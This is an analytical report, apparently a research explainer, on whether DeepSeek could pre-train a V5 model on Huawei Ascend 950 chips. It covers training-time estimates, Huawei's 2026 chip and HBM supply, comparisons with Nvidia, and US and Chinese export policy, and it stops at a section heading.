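The article leaves the technical details to a companion piece, but its assumptions for LongCat-2.0 suggest how it arrives at this speed. If MFU is 30% and productive time is 75%, the top of the article's range, a delivered speed of 0.11 PFLOPS implies a peak of 0.5 PFLOPS, which is probably the 950DT's BF16 speed. If productive time is in the middle of the range, the implied peak is about 0.66 PFLOPS. Either way, under this estimate DeepSeek would get much less than 30% of the chip's FP8 peak.

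At this lower speed, a 90-day run would need 27,000 chips instead of about 15,600, and Huawei's 16,000 chips would take about five months. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also estimate that 50,000 chips would take 33 to 146 days, depending on utilisation and failures.

### Whether 30% would hold in FP8

Huawei measured its 30% figure on older Ascend chips that lack FP8 circuits. Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak speed but does not make the whole training step twice as fast.

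Suppose a step takes 100 seconds in BF16 at an MFU of 30%. The useful arithmetic would take 30 seconds at peak speed, and the other 70 are spent on communication, memory access and waiting. If FP8 halves the 30 seconds and leaves the 70 unchanged, the step takes 85 seconds. Training becomes about 18% faster, but the MFU, now measured against the FP8 peak, falls to 15/85, or 17.6%. The K3-sized run would then take 149 days on 16,000 chips and 48 days on 50,000, almost the same as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate.

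FP8 would probably save some of the other 70 seconds too, because its numbers take up half as much memory. When the Shenzhen team profiled V4-Pro on the 910C (*SLAI T-Rex*), the kernels for ordinary matrix multiplication spent 96.3% of their time loading numbers and 52.5% multiplying them (the two overlap). FP8 numbers would load faster, but this would help less with sparse attention, where the delay comes mostly from gathering scattered data.

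DeepSeek's experience with FP8 suggests that 30% is optimistic. It reported an MFU of 43.7% for V3 relative to the H800's BF16 peak, but most of V3's matrix multiplications used FP8. Relative to the FP8 peak, MFU was about 22%, on hardware DeepSeek knew well. At 22%, the K3-sized run would take 120 days on 16,000 950DTs.

Newer Nvidia chips are also hard to keep busy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21%, again relative to the BF16 peak, for the American company Reflection AI's pre-training on B300s. The MFU was 18% when counting the time the run needed to get back up to speed after restarts. Reflection's model has only 23.4 billion active parameters, so there is less arithmetic per token to overlap with communication than in a model of K3's size.

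The Shenzhen results are more encouraging. The team's MFU of 34.22% equals about 0.27 PFLOPS per 910C, if the chip's peak is 0.78 PFLOPS. An MFU of 30% in FP8 would require only slightly more from each 950DT, 0.30 PFLOPS. But the Shenzhen cluster had only about 1,000 chips, so it would have needed about 14 months to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training, even without interruptions. A cluster 16 times as large would probably have a lower MFU, because more chips would have to wait for each other.

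The 88-day estimate also depends on the assumed peak speed and productive time. If the 950DT's real FP8 peak is 0.804 PFLOPS, the lower figure that 钛媒体 attributes to the manufacturer, the run would take 109 days. Productive time could be much higher than the assumed 60%. China Telecom claims availability of more than 96% for its Ascend cluster, and 95% productive time would shorten the 88-day run to 55 days.

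| MFU in FP8 | Productive time | K3-sized run on 16,000 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 55 days |
| 22% | 95% | 76 days |
| 30% | 60% | 88 days |
| 22% | 60% | 120 days |
| 15% | 40% | 263 days |

The last row uses the lower MFU that Huawei's published speed for Pangu Ultra MoE implies and the lowest productive share that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider. A first large run on a new chip seems more likely to take between 76 and 120 days than either extreme.

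### The claim that four Ascends equal one Nvidia chip

Liang told investors that systems of Ascend 950s can do everything that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems can, but that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that Huawei is two years behind. He would consider the two equivalent in price even if Huawei's systems cost twice as much for the same performance. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, four 950DTs would cost exactly twice as much as one B300, the accelerator that GB300 systems combine with Nvidia's own CPUs.

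| Comparison with the Ascend 950DT | Advantage of one Nvidia chip |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed, B300 | 2 times |
| Peak FP8 speed, B300 | 4.5 times |
| Inference on busy chips, DeepSeek's data, probably B200 | 2.7 to 2.8 times |
| Inference, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate, GB300 | 2.9 to 3.3 times |
| Training, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate, GB300 | 8 to 10 times |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for inference, and even a little unfavourable to Huawei. DeepSeek's live data from December, published half a year after the meeting, point to a ratio below three at high load. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also estimate that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, so the extra chips would not necessarily raise the electricity bill much.

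The claim is harder to judge for training, because nobody has published a test of the same model on both chips. The ratio depends on how much of its peak each chip delivers:

$$\text{ratio} = 4.5 \times \frac{\text{share of peak the B300 delivers}}{\text{share of peak the 950DT delivers}}$$

If both chips deliver the same share of their peak, the ratio is 4.5, close to Liang's figure. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 GB300s could complete the K3-sized run in about five days, which implies 1.1 PFLOPS per chip, or a quarter of the FP8 peak. In their estimate, the 950DT delivers only about 11% of its peak. Half of the gap they find comes from the hardware, and the rest comes from their assumption that an Ascend cluster achieves less than half the utilization.

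Reflection's results suggest that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's figure for Nvidia is generous. Reflection's MFU of 18% in BF16 is about 0.4 PFLOPS per B300, only 3.6 times what they expect from a 950DT. The models differ too much for this to be a fair comparison, and DeepSeek would probably get more out of a B300 than Reflection did. But the estimate of eight to ten requires training to be efficient on Nvidia's chips and inefficient on Huawei's.

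The choice of ratio changes the estimate of how much computing power DeepSeek's allocation provides. For training, 16,000 Ascend 950s are equivalent to 4,000 B-series chips by Liang's ratio, but to between 1,600 and 2,000 by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's.

### Experiments and failed runs

The K3-sized run would use about 1.4 million chip-days under the assumptions behind the 88-day estimate. If the final run is a fifth of the whole project, the project would use about 7 million chip-days. That would take 16,000 950DTs more than 14 months, or 50,000 nearly five months. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, who assume a lower speed per chip, conclude that such a project would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year.

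A trial model with a tenth of the active parameters and a tenth of the tokens needs a hundredth of the computation, which takes less than a day on 16,000 chips. But some problems appear only at larger sizes, as China Telecom found with its trillion-parameter model. A trial with half the parameters and half the tokens needs a quarter of the computation, which takes 22 days on the same cluster.

Liang said that DeepSeek could force through a very large training run but would not be able to do enough research beforehand. In Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributes even the talent gap between China and the US to computing power. In the transcript, he says this is because Chinese researchers get to run fewer experiments.

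A failed run costs more. The productive share of the time allows for crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, but not for a run that DeepSeek has to abandon because of a faulty kernel or unstable FP8 arithmetic. If each attempt has a probability *p* of failing halfway, and DeepSeek then starts again from the beginning, the expected total time is

$$t \times \left(1 + \frac{p}{2(1-p)}\right)$$

With a one-in-three chance of failure, the 88-day run takes 110 days on average, and with a one-in-two chance it takes 132 days. DeepSeek's reported failure with R2 suggests the risk is real. Engineers can reduce it by first training a smaller model on the same cluster.

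Money is less of an obstacle than chips for a model of K3's size. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, 16,000 950DTs would cost $320 million and 50,000 would cost $1 billion, excluding buildings and networks. DeepSeek's funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, according to 华尔街见闻. Liang told investors that the purchasing department would be doing extremely well if it spent 20 billion yuan in 2026, because so few chips were available. He also said that Huawei's chips should be written off over three years at most, compared with five for Nvidia's, because older ones would use too much electricity to be worth running. Spread over three years, the price of a 950DT comes to about $18 a day, so the chips would cost about $26 million for the K3-sized run and about $130 million for the whole project.

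李 and 温 quote Liang as saying that DeepSeek could not afford to train one of the largest models even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. The 200,000 Ascend 950s would cost $4 billion at the assumed price, more than half of the new capital, before any spending on research or on chips to serve the model.

### Smaller and mixed plans

DeepSeek could train V5 on fewer than 50,000 Ascend chips. A model the size of V4-Flash would take about ten days on 16,000 950DTs. That run would also help prepare for a larger one by testing the FP8 arithmetic, backward kernels and fault recovery on the same hardware. A V5 with as many active parameters as V4-Pro would take 39 days, or 53 at an MFU of 22%. It could still be better than V4-Pro if DeepSeek improved its design, data or post-training.

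DeepSeek could also divide the project between the two kinds of chip. If its 20,000 H-equivalents are H100s with the same MFU and productive time as the 950DTs, they would need about 140 days to do the four-fifths of the work that precedes a K3-sized final run. The 16,000 Ascends could then do the final run in 88 days. DeepSeek could therefore finish the project within a year using only the chips that Liang described in May, although it also needs many of them to serve users.

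Using both kinds of chip at once in a single run would be much harder. Different makers' chips use different software, communication systems and number formats, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training one model across them. It would be simpler to train on the first 30 trillion tokens with Nvidia chips, then transfer a checkpoint to the Ascends for the last 5 trillion, which the 16,000 950DTs could process in about 13 days. The Ascends would then avoid the early part of the run, when the weights are still random, but DeepSeek would have to match the two systems' calculations closely enough to keep the loss from jumping.

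A larger Ascend fleet would make such compromises unnecessary. If DeepSeek receives the 160,000 950DTs that Bloomberg reported in September, it could use 50,000 of them to train a model with 150 billion active parameters in about six weeks, or eight weeks at an MFU of 22%. It would still have 110,000 for running experiments and serving users.

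## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. A 50,000-chip cluster for V5 would use about 16% of them, and a 200,000-chip cluster would use about 62%. The main limit on production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies have only recently begun to make in quantity.

### From wafer to finished chip

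SMIC makes the Ascend 950's two logic dies with its N+3 process, which fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about half the density of the TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

SMIC probably has enough capacity for these dies. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 45% of them work, one wafer supplies about 32 chips at two dies each, and the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would need about 2,800 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecasts that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Phone processors need the same production lines, but even if only 15% of the dies worked, the Ascends would take up only about 14% of that capacity.

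Huawei also had a stock of foreign dies for its older chips. Patel and colleagues estimated the stock at more than 2.9 million dies, which TSMC had made and Huawei had obtained in violation of US export controls. In September 2025, they expected it to run out within nine months.

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins memory dies, stacks eight or more of them and connects them through tiny holes filled with metal. A single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 97% chance of success, 78% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 69% of twelve-layer ones. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its HBM production, and XMC, a smaller company, is starting to make HBM too.

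A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A failure at this stage can waste working dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages work. At that rate, 100,000 finished chips require the parts for 125,000.

### Why the 950DT is hit hardest

The 950PR probably uses memory close to LPDDR, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. The 910C uses HBM that Chinese companies bought abroad before the US controls took effect. The 950DT needs newer HBM, so it can't use either of these supplies.

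Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign-made stacks, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stock, or 10.4 million memory stacks, went to Huawei. Production through the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, leaving 2.8 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so after packaging losses the remaining stacks are enough for 280,000 chips. Smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stock used in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000 chips, for a 2026 total of 430,000.

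These old stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, so the four that fit on a 950DT would give it only 64 gigabytes. They are also too slow for the chip. The 96-gigabyte version needs 24-gigabyte stacks, and the announced 144-gigabyte version needs 36-gigabyte ones. Epoch AI expects mostly the 96-gigabyte version in 2026 because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

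### Estimates for 2026

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |
| Total | 1.5 million | |

These are Epoch AI's median estimates. The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. For Chinese HBM, Epoch's researchers start from a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. They assume Huawei gets 75% of this and all of XMC's output, which they estimate at a tenth of CXMT's.

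A memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so wafers started after July 2026 count towards 2027. If production rises in a straight line, CXMT will have reached only about 20,000 wafers a month by that July. The gradual rise and the delay together cut the estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If production rose a few months earlier or later, the number of 950DTs would change considerably.

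The smuggling estimate is the least certain. It assumes that unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors came from selling smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result speculative. In 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that this route had already closed, though they thought there could be others.

The total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The report doesn't support the number of 950DTs, which is the figure that matters for V5.

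#### Output in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI compares chips by peak FP8 speed and counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100. The 910C lacks FP8 circuits, so Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead and counts it as nearly 0.8 of an H100. On this basis, Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's share is less than 4%, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

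Much of Huawei's total is of little use for V5. The 950PRs account for about 380,000 H100-equivalents, the 910Cs for 340,000, and the 950DTs for only 160,000. The 910Cs would also count for much less if measured by FP8 speed.

#### Other figures

Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2025. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They also expected Huawei's total output to fall that year, from 805,000 chips in 2025. They thought the foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and that slower memory would not suit leading models. Their estimate for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's. Those 2 million stacks could supply 300,000 950DTs if they fitted the chip, Huawei got 75% of them and 80% survived packaging.

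The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with the newer estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents, since a hundred times that is 88 million, almost four times Nvidia's output for 2026. The claim would need a much lower starting figure, such as one that counts only chips made entirely with Chinese HBM.

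Huawei publishes few production figures. According to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with the 910C, up from more than 300 a year earlier. At 384 chips each, the increase would be about 270,000 chips. 华尔街见闻 attributes the 1,000 figure to the Ascend 950 SuperPoD. That is almost certainly a mistake, because 1,000 systems of 1,024 chips would need three times the estimated 950DT output for the whole year.

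### What V5 would take from the supply

The count of 320,000 assumes 96 gigabytes per chip. If Huawei put the same memory into 144-gigabyte chips, it could make only about 213,000.

| Number of 950DTs | Share of 2026 output, 96 GB chips | Share of 2026 output, 144 GB chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (DeepSeek's allocation in May) | 5% | 8% |
| 50,000 | 16% | 23% |
| 160,000 (planned for Inner Mongolia) | 50% | 75% |
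| 200,000 | 62% | 94% |

The row for 16,000 chips applies only if DeepSeek's allocation consists of 950DTs, which is unknown.

The chips planned for Inner Mongolia may not help train V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that they are for inference, not training, and that the cluster's timing depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. If DeepSeek wanted 50,000 more for training, its orders would total about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

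Other customers want the same chips. Huawei's cloud division rents out Ascend 950 systems, and one new building in its own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is reportedly meant to hold 100,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) that Xu has acknowledged Huawei can't meet demand even within China and has no capacity to expand abroad in the short term.

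Chips should be much less scarce in 2027. The forecast used for the 2026 estimate has CXMT reaching 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. With straight-line growth and the same five-month delay, Huawei would get more than three times as much Chinese HBM for chips finished in 2027 as in 2026, even if its share fell to 70%. That would be enough for roughly 500,000 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each, and a cluster of 50,000 would take a tenth of them. The start date of V5's pre-training therefore matters almost as much as its size, because in early 2027 DeepSeek would depend on the scarce chips made in 2026, while by the end of the year it could draw on a much larger supply.

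### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre is running about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

Epoch AI researchers Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on the buildings. They estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that inferred the electrical power available for computers. Blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that they were turning, so the buildings were probably in use. The researchers then used Huawei's estimated sales over time to work out which chips each building contained, assuming four months between sale and installation.

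This method cannot identify the chips directly, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. On these figures, Colossus 2 has more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which records construction at the Horinger site, projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would equal about 81,000 H100s, the same as Horinger's current capacity.

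Electricity and buildings are a smaller problem. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the US. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the Ascends made in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, although many existing buildings lack the cooling for them.

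### The Ascend 960 and 970

Huawei has moved up the launch of its next training chip. David Wang, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960 series was previously due in the fourth quarter of 2027. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

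| | 950DT | 960DT | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s |

The figures for the 970 are targets from 2025, when Xu said that Huawei was still settling some of its specifications.

An early 960DT would not by itself increase the total computing power Huawei can produce. The chip does twice as much arithmetic as a 950DT but has three times the memory of the 96-gigabyte version. The HBM in 300,000 of those 950DTs, which together provide 300,000 PFLOPS, would be enough for 100,000 960DTs, which would provide only 200,000 PFLOPS. DeepSeek would still benefit, because it would need half as many chips for the same peak speed, which would mean fewer failures and less communication between chips. The 970 would do twice as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the 960DT.

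Huawei also cut the planned Atlas 960 SuperPoD from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited by 三立新聞網 see this as a sign of limited production capacity and scarce HBM. That is possible, but a customer who wants 16,000 chips can buy four of the smaller systems, which need just as much memory. Difficulty building or selling such a large machine could explain the change equally well. Huawei says it can connect these systems into clusters of up to a million chips, according to 财经网. At the 2026 rate, Huawei would need about three years to produce a million 950DTs.

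### Why Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay behind

Some of Huawei's output in 2026 depends on foreign HBM that it cannot easily replace. The 910C accounts for almost two-fifths of that year's output, measured in H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes the old HBM it uses will run out by the end of the year. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, little more than its 2026 total and about 1% of Nvidia's output.

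Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's lead comes to depend less on memory supply and more on chip performance. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, it has only 11 times as much HBM, but its chips do 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so it still has about 100 times as much computing power.

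Huawei's chips fall further behind because SMIC can't buy the machines it would need to catch up with TSMC. The 950 and 960 use the same SMIC process, and the process expected for the 970 fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei therefore has to double its speeds mainly by using larger dies or putting more dies in each package, and both make defects more costly. It plans to stack logic dies in Ascend chips from 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do so. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to roughly match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 arrived.

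More memory alone would not let Huawei match Nvidia's output. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

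Epoch AI's forecast would be wrong if several things went better than it expects, such as CXMT's expansion, SMIC's process or Huawei's stacking of logic dies. Better software could also narrow the gap in practice, since H100-equivalents measure only peak speed. The 960DT will provide an early test. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), its memory will run at 9.6 terabytes per second, faster than the B300's. If Huawei ships the chip in large numbers in early 2027 with Chinese memory, China's HBM industry will have advanced much faster than the forecasts assume. Huawei is also designing its own HBM and will present a paper on it at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The design won't increase supply until a factory can produce it in volume.

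Huawei could supply a single cluster of 50,000 chips without catching up with Nvidia if DeepSeek gets priority over other buyers. The national gap in chip supply still limits how many large models Chinese companies can train and serve at once.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei is the largest of several Chinese AI chip suppliers. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, compared with about 800,000 from Huawei. Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren has disclosed that more than 10,000 of its chips are in use. Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and Enflame also make AI chips.

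DeepSeek could not easily add these chips to an Ascend cluster to train V5, for the same reasons it is hard to combine Ascend and Nvidia chips in one training run. Each additional chipmaker would bring its own communication software and another set of kernels, whose results would have to match those from the other chips.

Separate jobs are much easier to divide among different makers' chips, and platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can do this. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest using the other chips for experiments, fine-tuning and inference, which would leave the Ascends free for the main run. However, some of the other chipmakers also compete with Huawei for CXMT's HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of that HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more chips. While HBM is scarce, some of the extra chips these companies make will use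 HBM that could have gone into 950DTs.

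## Export controls, Beijing's pressure and what the plan signals

DeepSeek has few legal ways to get Nvidia chips for training V5, even if it would prefer them. The US bars sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China, Beijing restricts imports of the older ones that the US permits, and new US rules have made it harder to rent chips abroad since November 2026.

### What the US allows

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. The rule followed on 13 January 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), and took effect two days later. The rule offers case-by-case review for chips below two limits: 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak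 speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits per number, using the number format that gives the highest result.

| | TPP | Memory speed | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 16,000 | 4.8 TB/s | case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8 TB/s | presumption of denial |
| Ascend 950DT, for comparison | about 8,000 | 4 TB/s | – |

The best Nvidia chip that DeepSeek could legally buy therefore does about twice as much arithmetic per second as a 950DT.

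The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to certify that chip sales to China will not delay American orders, and caps shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers. A US laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users. The US government also takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

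Few H200s reached China in the first half of the year. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Licences were not the main obstacle by then. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records that list approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the note "Approved, not shipped". If most of these chips are H200s, their computing power would roughly equal that of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

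#### Renting chips abroad

Many Chinese companies have trained models on Nvidia chips in other countries. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues on a Shanghai AI conference held in July, Graylin writes that leading Chinese models are still trained largely on Blackwell-class chips at offshore partners.

Since November 2023, the US has required a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese companies' own sites abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the requirement still applied. But a foreign company could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

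This route narrowed in November 2026. Nvidia reportedly began requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and it adds licensing requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). ABC News reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a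 90-day delay, which may apply only to some of the requirements.

Chinese companies felt the effects within weeks. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, with Tencent considering up to half, according to the Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026).

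The report on V5 came out 13 days before the rule, so the rule did not prompt the plan, although DeepSeek may have expected a similar rule.

#### Policy that changes often

US policy is also hard to plan around. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts. It then allowed sales of the more powerful H200 and within a year restricted rentals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster in the months before.

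Congress could change the rules again. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress review chip sales to China and ban Blackwell sales there for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). DeepSeek itself is also a political target. The House Select Committee on the CCP told the Commerce Department in a letter that technical support from Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve R1 dramatically. Developing a model like V5 could take a year or more, so DeepSeek has reason to prefer a slower chip whose supply Washington cannot stop at short notice.

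### What Beijing tells companies to buy

Beijing's policy is harder to date because the authorities seem to act mainly through import approvals and informal instructions. Beijing began refusing Chinese companies permission to buy H200s when the US opened sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reports that in late July market sources described direct pressure on AI companies to use more Chinese chips.

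In August Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, through case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences allow each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of the chips must stay outside the mainland. If Beijing set that condition, it conflicts with the American rule, which offers case-by-case review only for users in China and Macau and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. Together, the two allowances would provide more computing power than all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips.

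DeepSeek may find it harder than most companies to resist such pressure. Officials had encouraged it to use Ascend before the failed attempt to train R2. Graylin writes that the company is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on investors expecting state support.

But the pressure has not amounted to a ban on Nvidia chips. In May Liang still expected most of DeepSeek's new machines to be Nvidia's, according to the leaked transcript. If DeepSeek does choose Ascend for V5, it could be responding to official pressure or making an ordinary business decision because it can't get enough Nvidia chips.

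### How analysts read the plan

Shan and Patel forecast that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They cite how well the two companies' needs fit together and pressure from inside and outside China. This could happen even if DeepSeek pre-trains V5 on Nvidia chips, because serving a popular model can occupy most of a company's accelerators.

They also consider Huawei's software ecosystem mature, whereas Epoch AI thinks CANN is years behind CUDA. The two sides may disagree partly because they are thinking of different users. DeepSeek has written fast kernels for its own models and has had help from Huawei's engineers. A smaller company with a different model design and no such help could still find Ascend difficult to use.

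Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that China is approaching practical self-sufficiency, but that this takes a lot of chips, time, power and engineering work. They point out that training a model like Kimi K3 takes only about a quarter of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs, so a Chinese company can build a strong model without one of the world's largest clusters. This is a good argument for models of K3's size, but not for the largest ones. A model with 800 billion active parameters, which Liang considered the size of the world's biggest, would take about seven times as much computation.

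Epoch AI's production estimates suggest that a successful run would do little to ease the national shortage. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and showing that its chips can train V5 would not increase how many it makes. Better software would get more work out of each chip, but even if it doubled the useful output of every Ascend chip and Nvidia's software did not improve, Huawei's total would still be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

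STAR Market Daily says instead that the cost of moving training software to Chinese chips determines how large their market can become, according to Eastmoney's copy of its report. Companies bear most of this cost when they move their first model, but each major change in design brings some of it back.

In 2026 the supply limit Epoch AI describes matters more than the difficulty of moving to Ascend, because Huawei can't meet existing demand and more customers wouldn't increase its chip sales. Once Chinese memory production grows, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, Huawei will need more customers who train models on Ascend, and the difficulty of moving will matter more. DeepSeek's published libraries make the move easier, mostly for companies whose models resemble DeepSeek's.

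### Whether the controls work

Export controls affect Huawei in different ways. Limits on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers by reducing the supply of foreign chips, while limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory reduce the number and quality of the chips Huawei can make. A government could allow more H200 sales to China while tightening the limits on machines and memory, or do the opposite.

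#### The case that controls built a rival

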